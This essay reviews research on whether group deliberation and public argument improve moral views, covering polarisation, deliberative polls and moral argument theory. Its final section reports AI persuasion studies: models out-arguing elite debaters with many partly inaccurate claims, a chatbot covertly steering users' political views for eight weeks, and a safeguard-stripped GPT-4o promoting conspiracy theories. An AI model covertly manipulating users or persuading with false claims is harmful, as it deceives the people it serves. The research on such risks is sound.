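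A more utilitarian verdict is better only if utilitarianism is right about the case. Someone who thinks the journalist had a duty to expose the murder will conclude that discussion made the groups' verdicts slightly worse. People can also reach utilitarian verdicts for bad reasons. In some of the studies Keshmirian reviews, people with psychopathic traits gave such verdicts more often, apparently because they cared less about rules, not because they cared more about the greater good.

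Several experiments found that people made more utilitarian judgments after deliberating, so some psychologists have treated such judgments as a sign of careful thought. But PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules. If reflection can move people in either direction, researchers cannot tell whether a group reasoned well from which way its judgments shifted.

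The gap between public and private ratings matters on any moral theory. In the first experiment, groups agreed on verdicts that were, on average, more approving than the ratings their members gave alone soon afterwards. On the reflection reading of "better view", the private ratings are probably better evidence of what people think after hearing the arguments. An ethics committee could therefore take a secret vote after its discussion, as well as recording the verdict its members agreed on.

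### Whether the majority prevails

If moral questions were purely matters of judgment in Laughlin's sense, the side that started with more supporters would usually win. The experiments only partly support this prediction. In the groups that Keshmirian and her co-authors studied, the members' average private rating predicted the group's verdict. Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in Moral Dilemmas*, found no significant effect of majority influence on how utilitarian their groups became. Minority influence did have an effect, especially in explaining how initial disagreement shaped the final verdict.

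In the results of Navajas and colleagues, the person in the middle seems to have an advantage, but this person often belongs to a majority. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, the middle rating is 9 and the average is 6.3, so the average becomes more extreme if everyone moves towards 9. This helps explain why discussion made opinion more extreme in 41% of their debates and more moderate in 43%. Evenly spread groups were more likely to become moderate.

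People may also follow a majority without hearing any argument, as they did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets (2017) told people what share of others favoured each option in a moral dilemma. People moved towards a majority that favoured keeping a moral rule, but not towards one that favoured breaking it for the greater good. One possible reason is that people who keep to rules seem more trustworthy. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, discussion moved groups towards breaking rules for the greater good, so they were probably doing more than following the socially safer view.

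Researchers disagree about whether conformity changes people's private moral judgments or only their public ones. Keshmirian describes a 2018 study in which people changed only the judgments they gave in public, and a 2019 study in which their private judgments changed too. Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023) found that strangers on a video call could also sway people's moral judgments. Strong moral conviction gives some protection against conformity, but it would also help someone resist a majority that was right. In a study of attitudes to torture, people who saw their opposition as a matter of moral conviction were better able to resist a majority that favoured it.

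### Why some groups polarise and others moderate

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme after discussion. It happens partly because members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour, want one another's approval, and grow more confident when others agree. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) found that discussion made groups of relatively prejudiced American high-school students more prejudiced, and groups of relatively unprejudiced students less so. Discussion pushed each group further in the direction it already leaned, whether or not that was towards the better view.

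David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) found polarisation among adults in Colorado. They recruited about sixty people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened out those whose politics did not match their city's. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals' private views were mostly more liberal, and the conservatives' more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike, and the views of participants from the two cities were further apart.

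In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to study and discuss the issues, and then survey them again. Mercier and Sperber describe one in Omagh, Northern Ireland, where a bomb had killed 29 people in 1998. Catholics and Protestants discussed education, including religiously mixed schools, without becoming more divided. They changed their minds on several points, learned a good deal about education policy, and came to see one another as more trustworthy and open to reason.

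America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Texas in September 2019, was much larger. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to return fell by about half. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own party's most expensive proposals. The views of a control group changed little.

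| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 60 people from two cities | More than 500 registered voters from across the country |
| Groups | Like-minded | Politically mixed |
| Materials | No balanced briefing | A briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and sessions with experts from both sides |
| Moderation | None | Trained moderators |
| Length | One short session | A long weekend |
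| Task | Agree on a group answer if possible | No group decision |

Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Mixed groups and balanced materials give people arguments they have not heard. Moderators can stop a confident majority from dominating. Dissenters have less reason to give in when the group does not have to agree.

A Finnish experiment helps to separate these causes. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) had like-minded people discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, but groups with a facilitator and rules for fair discussion did not. So like-minded groups do not always polarise, and a designer who cannot recruit a mixed group can try to prevent polarisation with a facilitator and similar rules.

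Preventing polarisation does not necessarily improve people's moral views. An American deliberative poll in 1850 might have brought slaveholders and abolitionists closer together on a plan to end slavery over sixty years. Both sides would have become more moderate, but the abolitionists' views would have become worse.

### Confidence and knowledge

Deliberative polls measure how opinions change, but not who changed them. In the University of Amsterdam master's thesis *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) tried to infer who influenced whom in the America in One Room poll, using a version of DeGroot's model. Sahrani simulated opinion changes under different rules for setting people's trust weights and compared them with the real changes. Trust based on "ego", roughly people's confidence in their own views, matched the data better than trust based on knowledge. Sahrani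 concludes that well-informed people do not necessarily persuade others.

This evidence is indirect, because the model estimates who influenced whom from people's opinions, and it reproduces only some of the patterns in the data. But it fits what Navajas and colleagues found about confident moderates. Confident people's influence would matter less if they were usually right, but on moral questions people get little feedback that could correct misplaced confidence.

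Sahrani also examines a benefit of discussion that does not require anyone to persuade anyone else. People reach "meta-agreement" when they agree on what a dispute is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. Suppose that three school governors must choose between banning caning, keeping it, and letting parents decide, and that they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
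|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ban | Parents decide | Keep |
| Ben | Parents decide | Keep | Ban |
| Cara | Keep | Ban | Parents decide |

Two of the three prefer a ban to letting parents decide, two prefer letting parents decide to keeping the cane, and two prefer keeping the cane to a ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. Suppose discussion leads them all to see the question as how much caning to allow, with parental choice as the middle option. Cara still wants to keep the cane, but she now prefers parental choice to a ban. Letting parents decide then beats each other option by two votes to one.

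In Sahrani's simulations, adding meta-agreement made such cycles less common. This would help a committee reach a stable decision, but the decision might still be wrong, and in this example some parents would go on having their children caned.

### An experiment to separate improvement from agreement

A better experiment would compare groups that start with opposite majorities on the same question. Researchers could recruit people who disagree about caning and randomly assign them to groups of five, half with four supporters and one opponent, and half with the reverse. Everyone would read the same balanced briefing. Participants would give their views privately before the discussion, just after it and six months later.

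If people simply follow the majority, lone opponents and lone supporters should be about equally unlikely to win their groups over. But suppose lone opponents persuade a majority in 30 groups out of 100, and lone supporters in only 10. Something must then be giving the opponents an advantage. If the groups were solving an equation instead, a lone member with the right answer might persuade nearly every group, and one with the wrong answer almost none.

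The advantage might come from confidence or respectability instead of better arguments. An experiment could test this by showing members of some groups only one another's votes and confidence, and members of other groups one another's arguments without names or votes. If opponents did better only in the groups that read arguments, the arguments would be the likely cause.

Even so, the winning arguments might be flattering or easy to remember instead of sound. The researchers would need a standard that a group cannot meet just by agreeing. On the reflection reading, they could ask other people to study caning separately for a year, with the best material from both sides and nobody to impress. Mercier and Sperber would expect people who think alone to hold more firmly to their initial views, so each person would need a tutor who raised objections to whatever they currently believed. Their conclusions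 would be a useful standard only if people who started on opposite sides reached similar views.

If both sets of discussion groups moved towards those conclusions, and their members still held the new views six months later, discussion would have improved their views by this standard. If each group instead moved towards its own majority's view, discussion would only have produced agreement. A moral realist could object that a year of study might leave everyone with the same false assumptions from childhood. Repeating the experiment in countries where people grow up with very different views of punishment would reduce this risk, but would not help with an error shared by all those countries.

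## Whether argument changes the moral views of whole societies

Even a long deliberative poll lasts only days, but a society can argue about a moral question for decades. Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm think that argument pushes opinion in a predictable direction over such long periods, and they call their explanation moral argument theory.

### How repeated argument could move opinion one way

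The theory starts from the kinds of reasons people give for their moral views. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorts these reasons into six kinds. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity concern the group, its order and its ideals. In surveys, nearly everyone says that harm and fairness matter to their moral judgments, but many people care much less about loyalty, authority and purity. The paper calls these people moral liberals, and people who care about all six kinds moral conservatives.

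The theory also assumes that only some arguments can be used for a given position. For example, the case for same-sex marriage mostly appeals to fairness and liberty, while the case against it mostly appeals to purity and authority. The side with more support from arguments about harm, fairness and liberty has what the researchers call the argument advantage.

Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. In each round, everyone hears the case for one randomly chosen person's opinion. The case for same-sex marriage changes the minds of 10% of opponents. The case against it changes the minds of 10% of conservative supporters but only 5% of liberal supporters, because appeals to purity seldom move liberals.

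In the first round, 25 of every 1,000 liberals become supporters and about 12 become opponents. Among 1,000 conservatives, 25 switch each way, so their support stays the same. But supporters now outnumber opponents overall, so in the next round conservatives hear the case for same-sex marriage slightly more often than the case against it, and their support begins to rise too. After 30 rounds, 75% of liberals and 63% of conservatives are supporters. After 50 rounds, the figures are 84% and 74%.

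In general, let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *q* the share of the population that is liberal. Conservative support changes by *k* × *q* × (*l* − *c*) per round, where *k* is the chance that someone hears an argument multiplied by the chance that a contrary argument persuades a conservative (0.1 in the example).

The gap between the groups grows for about 30 rounds before it starts to close, so an observer might think they were polarising when both were moving the same way. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) apply this idea to American politics in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization* (2019), Baldassarri and Park, who were not part of the Stockholm group, describe a similar pattern in which Democrats adopt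 progressive views on moral issues early and Republicans adopt them later.

### Forty-four years of American opinion

Testing the theory requires a measure of argument advantage that does not depend on how opinion has moved. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes such a measure. Participants answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", they tick those that support their answer, and then those they expect the other side to use. Someone who ticks two of the four generally accepted kinds of argument for "yes" and one for "no" has a score for "yes" of 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The argument advantage of "yes" is the average score across participants, which can range from −1 to 1.

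Liberals and conservatives largely agree about these scores. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the two groups' ratings. People can apparently recognise which arguments fit a position even when they reject that position.

In 2019 Strimling, Vartanova and their colleagues compared scores for harm and fairness with American opinion on 74 moral issues between 1972 and 2016. Nautilus reports that the larger a position's advantage on these scores, the faster it gained support among both liberals and conservatives. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) states that the scores explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Support from loyalty, authority and purity explained little.

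Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues note in *Trends in public opinion* that American opinion moved dramatically on gay rights and barely at all on abortion. The theory accounts well for this difference. The right of same-sex couples to marry has a score of 0.47, while legal abortion for any reason scores −0.01, because each side of the abortion debate can say that it is preventing harm.

A law against marriage between Black and white Americans scores −0.40, so the theory also fits the long rise in approval of these marriages that Gallup recorded. But the people who supplied the scores live in a country where most people already approve. In 1958 many white Americans would have said that such marriages harmed the children. If a view's success changes which arguments people find applicable, the scores partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict.

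A forecast avoids this problem. Before the results of the next national survey came out, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson published predictions for 102 opinions, 60 of which the survey then measured. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of these, compared with 60% for a method that extended past trends. But their typical (root mean square) error was 5.4 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 5.7 points from predicting no change.

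The researchers had reasons to expect less accurate predictions. The pandemic had forced the survey online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol had probably also shifted opinion on related questions. When the researchers excluded 14 such questions, which they had not originally planned to do, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change 76% of the time. They expect the theory to do better over longer periods, because the effects of single events fade while arguments keep moving opinion in the same direction.

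By that reasoning, the recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage should be temporary. The fall is still awkward for the theory, because few opinions have a larger argument advantage. If support is still below its peak in ten years, the theory will be hard to defend.

### Ninety-four societies

In the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested the theory across much of the world, using surveys that had asked the same moral questions in different years. They registered their main analysis in advance and asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments on 33 issues. The two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly. The table gives some of the results. The odds are the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. A figure of 1.9 means the odds are multiplied by 1.9 over ten years, which would take support from 30% to about 45%.

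| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds multiplied per decade by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Suicide can be justified | 0.18 | 1.26 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
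| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |

Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the scores account for about 40% of the differences between issues. In the registered analysis, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen from another. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies whose members rely more on considerations of harm and fairness.

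These results are good for such a simple theory, but there are important exceptions. Strimling and colleagues single out immigrants' rights, which lost support despite a large argument advantage. They suggest that as migration increased, people worried more about its social and economic consequences, concerns that the list of moral arguments leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose in the 35 countries with data, although arguments from harm count against it. The issues also overlap (two concern homosexuality, two sex before marriage and three abortion), so the study contains fewer than 33 independent tests.

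### Who changes their mind, and who does the talking

Nobody in these surveys reported changing their mind because of an argument. Jansson and Strimling looked for such changes directly by asking 375 people their opinions on nine issues before and after they read short arguments. One argument for banning pornography was that the industry exploits women, and another was that pornography promotes sinful behaviour. As the theory predicts, arguments from harm and fairness shifted the opinions of both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity shifted those of conservatives.

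Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one that Jansson and Strimling describe, appeals to loyalty, authority and purity also moved liberals, as long as the appeals supported a liberal position. Campaigners may therefore be able to change a position's argument advantage by finding new arguments for it. Jansson and Strimling wrote an argument that same-sex marriage supports social order because stable relationships are the foundation of a stable society. But Strimling told Nautilus that people can stretch the arguments for a position "a bit but not that much".

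If argument moves opinion, people who argue more often should have moved further. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this in two American surveys, with 17,653 and 4,395 respondents. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the opinion with the argument advantage. An increase of one standard deviation in discussion frequency was associated with 13% higher odds of holding it, which is the difference between a 70% chance and about a 72.5% chance. The association was stronger on issues with a larger argument advantage. Among conservatives, there was no association in the smaller survey, and in the larger one frequent discussion was associated with about 6% lower odds.

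Eriksson and colleagues expected little effect among conservatives, because in their model the two kinds of argument cancel out when conservatives talk among themselves. But discussion might make people more typical of their own side, or people with typical views might enjoy politics more and so discuss it more. The small conservative shift in the larger survey fits these explanations better, although they don't explain why the effect was so much stronger among liberals. Each survey recorded only once how often each person talked, so neither can show whether the talking or the opinion came first.

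### Whether people mean their arguments from harm

Morgenroth, Ryan and colleagues (2025) question whether people who defend a moral view by citing harm hold that view because of harm, in *The strategic use of harm-based moral arguments*. They ran seven studies with 3,431 Americans, mainly about abortion and the decriminalisation of sex work. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes the studies individually in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*.

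Supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both said harm was very important to their position, but how much they cared about harm in general did not predict which side they were on. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. The results for abortion were similar.

The researchers then told some participants that decriminalising sex work would make it more harmful, and told others that it would make it less harmful. Opponents of decriminalisation who were told that harm would increase rated harm as highly important. Those told that it would decrease gave harm less importance and stressed other concerns, such as purity. In the final studies, Republicans and Democrats both judged arguments from harm the most convincing to use on political opponents.

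We would expect this from Williams's account of the market for rationalisations, but it is also compatible with moral argument theory, which does not depend on speakers being sincere. An insincere argument can still persuade a listener, and people may choose arguments from harm because they have learned that these work on nearly everyone. Participants protected their existing views from unwelcome evidence, but the theory requires only that a few people change their minds each year. Fairness did predict support for decriminalisation, and arguments from fairness are among those that are generally accepted according to the theory.

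The theory would face a greater problem if skilful speakers could find an argument from harm for any position. Every argument advantage would then shrink towards zero, and opinion would stop moving in a consistent direction. This hasn't happened with prostitution, even though both sides talk about harm. In the 2025 study, the view that prostitution can be justified had an argument advantage of 0.33, and the odds of holding it rose by about 28% a decade.

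Strategic appeals to harm are a stronger reason to doubt that people learn what is harmful through public argument. If people cite harm only when it helps their side, a society could argue about harm for decades and learn little about who is being hurt.

### Other explanations of the trend

Opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Jansson and Strimling say that opinion has moved too fast for this to be the explanation. Support for same-sex marriage is a good test because it rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. If adult life lasts about 60 years, about 43% of adults were replaced in that time. Even if 80% of the newcomers supported same-sex marriage and only 10% of those they replaced had done so, support would have risen by 30 points, not 44. Replacement also cannot explain the recent fall of six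 points in three years, when only about 5% of adults were replaced. It probably contributed to the rise, but it does not explain why the young thought differently.

Economic development could explain that. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become richer, their members worry less about security and care more about self-expression and individual rights. Strimling and colleagues object that nobody has used this idea to explain why opinion moves faster on some issues than on others. But it seems easy to use it that way. If security makes people care less about purity and authority, positions that depend on those values will lose the most support, whether or not anyone argues about them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* tests a related idea, that people's underlying values are changing, with liberty and care becoming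 more relevant and purity less so. Moral argument theory assumes that those values stay fixed over the decades being studied.

Wealth and argument may also work together. In the model, conservatives change only by following liberals, so if there are no liberals, *q* is zero and opinion never changes. Arguments from harm and liberty against slavery were available for thousands of years while most societies accepted it. Perhaps too few people then were unmoved by appeals to authority and tradition. Growing security could have produced more such people, and argument could then have changed opinion.

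Researchers could try to separate the effects of argument and wealth by comparing countries that grew rich at similar rates but differed in how freely people could argue. Strimling told Nautilus that the process can't work unless people discuss the issues. If acceptance of homosexuality rose just as fast where governments suppressed discussion of it, wealth would be the better explanation.

Powerful states and international elites can also spread their norms. According to world society theory, governments adopt the norms of a global elite to gain acceptance abroad, and their citizens' views may follow. Strong states sometimes use force instead, as Britain did against other countries' slave trades. Such outside pressure could help explain why societies have changed in such similar ways. When Strimling and colleagues repeatedly split the societies they studied into two random halves, the correlation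 between the halves' changes was always between 0.57 and 0.95. But outside pressure is a poor explanation of changes inside the United States, since no stronger state was pressing Americans to accept same-sex marriage.

Hanson's explanation is more pessimistic. He thinks that modern cultures face so little famine, war and competition that nothing removes harmful changes in their values, so they drift. In *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests why the drift might have a direction. Evolution may have led people to judge their social rank by how wealthy they are. Almost everyone in a rich country is wealthy by ancestral standards, so they may all be acting as if they had high status. He thinks this predicts less violence and wider moral concern, but also lower fertility.

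The survey evidence counts against directionless drift. In the 2025 study, changes in the earlier part of the period correlated at 0.66 with changes in the later part, which random drift would not produce. The correlation doesn't rule out wealth as a common cause, but Hanson would need to explain why the same wealthy people became more accepting of homosexuality and less accepting of adultery. His worry about missing selection also concerns which cultures survive. A culture can survive by conquering its neighbours, so its survival is poor evidence that its moral views are better.

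### Whether opinion moves towards better views

Argument probably moves moral opinion, but how much of the trend it explains is uncertain. This doesn't show that argument moves opinion towards better views, because argument advantage measures how many people will listen to a kind of argument, which may have little to do with how good the argument is.

*Trends in public opinion* argues that liberals move public opinion in their direction because they refuse to be influenced by certain kinds of argument, and conservatives keep having to catch up. This should trouble anyone who hopes the better argument wins. In DeGroot's model, too, people gain influence by being stubborn. If a large minority listened only to appeals to purity and everyone else listened to all kinds of argument, the same process would move opinion towards purity. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*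 explains that this is unlikely in practice because almost nobody gives more weight to purity, authority and loyalty than to harm, fairness and liberty. But that is a fact about human psychology, and a moral realist needs a further reason to think that human psychology favours the truth.

One possible reason is that arguments everyone accepts are a natural basis for rules that meet Habermas's standard, which is that everyone could accept them. On the problem-solving reading of "better view", complaints about harm and unfairness also help a society find its problems. Both points have some force, but people who agree that harm matters can still disagree about what counts as harm and whose harm counts, just as planters could agree that cruelty was wrong and deny that slavery was cruel.

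Growing acceptance of suicide shows how much the two claims can differ. Opinion has moved as the theory predicts, but someone who believes that life is sacred will think it has moved the wrong way. Someone who cares only about harm may think so too, if they expect greater acceptance to lead to more deaths. On the reflection reading, we could check whether people who study suicide carefully for a long time change their views in the same direction as the public. If they don't, the trend would be evidence only of which arguments spread most easily.

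Sauer makes a broader case for improvement that doesn't depend on who wins arguments. He holds that social change tends towards moral progress, though it has no final destination and can reverse. Each generation passes on only some of its norms and practices, and he thinks the process that selects them favours better ones. As societies grow, for example, they have reason to include more people in cooperation on fairer terms. Scientists discredit false beliefs about group differences, and people who try new ways of living show that old prohibitions were unnecessary. Institutions then preserve these gains. Once same-sex couples can legally marry, for instance, the next generation can grow up with that right and doesn't have to win the argument again.

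Sauer places progress mainly in institutions rather than individual minds, and he counts desirable social changes as moral progress even when nobody's values have improved. He is also an anti-realist. Huemer thinks moral truth explains why societies have converged, but Sauer denies that there is any convergence to explain, because he thinks people across cultures and periods have always shared their basic values. If he is right, the surveys mostly record changes in how people apply those values.

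Institutions also preserve mistakes. Laws protecting slavery meant that each new generation of slaveowners didn't have to win the argument for it again. Growth doesn't reliably widen moral concern either, since the British Empire enslaved more people as it expanded. Sauer answers that progress requires the right mechanisms working through the right institutions. This makes his theory more plausible but less reassuring, because a designer still has to find out which institutions are right.

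Sauer takes his slogan, "things refuse to be mismanaged for long", from an essay by Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that under a cruel government the governor's life is not safe. This check on cruelty works only when victims can make trouble for the people mistreating them, so it does not protect farm animals.

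## Whether persuasion can be kept tied to good reasons

Farm animals cannot protest, so they depend on people to argue for them. Those people may lose to an industry with more money and better speakers, regardless of who is right. If persuasive skill and resources are unrelated to the merit of a view, open debate favors whoever has more of them, and this could easily outweigh the slight advantage that Alexander expects good reasons to have.

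We can test a method of persuasion by using it to argue each side of a question. A method that moves listeners equally far in either direction works regardless of merit, while one that works better for the side with the better case is at least partly tied to reasons. The test requires knowing which side has the better case, so it is much easier to run on factual questions than on moral ones.

### Stories on the doorstep

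In deep canvassing, campaigners visit voters at home, swap personal stories with them and listen without criticising. A well-known early study of such conversations turned out to be fake. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016) reports that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who helped to uncover the fraud, then ran a real experiment and found that one conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of attitudes to about the 56th.

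Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which parts of the conversation mattered. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters who had joined what looked like an unrelated series of surveys. In the full conversation, canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvassers also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories on both sides. A control group had a brief chat about something else.

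The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. On average, voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the policies in the surveys, compared with 29% in the control group. The full conversation took longer, 11 minutes instead of 5, but in a second experiment longer conversations worked no better.

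In canvassing, stories seem to persuade people more than good listening does. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the canvasser more persuasive. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compared kinds of story and found support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone in the other group.

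A story can give people a good reason to change their minds. A voter who has never met an unauthorised immigrant may not know what it is like to fear deportation, and Anderson thinks powerful people lack this kind of information. But a true story about a murder committed by an immigrant would also hold a listener's attention, and might well move attitudes the other way. The canvassers told only sympathetic stories, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether storytelling favours the better view. Any single story is also poor evidence of what usually happens.

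On the reflection reading of "better view", we could ask whether voters would keep their new opinion after learning how typical the story was and hearing the best story from the other side. If they would, the first story probably drew their attention to something they care about; otherwise, it worked more like an advertisement. Either way, the method helps only groups whose experiences someone can recount, so a canvasser can pass on an immigrant's own account of being deported but not a hen's account of living in a cage.

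### When AI argues better than people

AI makes the problem more urgent because one system can hold millions of conversations at once. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

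| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the groups of people. Suppose two sides of a dispute talk to equal numbers of opponents, and one side converts 48% of them using AI while the other converts 30% using skilled humans. The side with AI then makes 62% of all conversions. If that side has the worse view, its lead from using AI would easily outweigh a one-point advantage for good reasons like the one in the town example.

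AI's lead came mostly from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

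This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that participants ignored reasons. Someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to them than someone who hears 12. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. AI would be doing what Mill wanted from a good advocate in the first case and exploiting a bad habit in the second, but their data cannot distinguish between the two.

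Making AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Instructions to use deep canvassing worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people fear, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average.

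The falsehoods do not seem to have made the difference in persuading people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive. If that holds generally, an honest advocate can stick to the truth without losing much persuasiveness.

Most of AI's effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to people had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But a campaign could talk to the same people repeatedly. The findings also complicate proposals to hand moral decisions to AI, because the people examining a system would have to judge its arguments even though it can out-argue them.

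### Open and hidden persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through a debate. Outside the laboratory, a company that controlled a popular chatbot might try to steer users' opinions without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

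On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The hidden version rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The mentions were also short and had little effect on the people who saw them. The comparison somewhat favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. But hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect even among participants whose conversations had offered an opportunity for it within a day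 of the final survey.

Participants who had the hidden version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more customers. Velez and colleagues warn that a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, and that even a small effect could decide a close election. Their results still suggest that people's attention is scarcer than skill at arguing. Money can buy attention, so cheap AI advocates would not by themselves allow a poor campaign to compete equally with a rich one.

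### The same advocate on both sides

If both sides have equally skilled advocates, the side with the better case should win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something close to this. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The same AI model then argued for it with some participants and against it with others. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false, so the model nearly always had the better case when it argued against them.

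Arguing for the truth had no advantage on average. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. An ordinary version of the model gave similar results. However, very large changes in belief more often favoured the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

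When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered it by 11. The difference was partly because the model often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But it could still mislead people by using true facts selectively. An advocate for slavery under the same rule could have described the real hardships of northern factory workers at length and said nothing about whipping.

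The case for the truth had a greater advantage in changing what people were willing to share. In another experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory greatly reduced the proportion who would post in its favour, while hearing the case for it had little effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. In moral disputes, the same caution may keep people from challenging popular views. In 1958, for example, worry about reputation would have discouraged Americans from defending interracial marriage.

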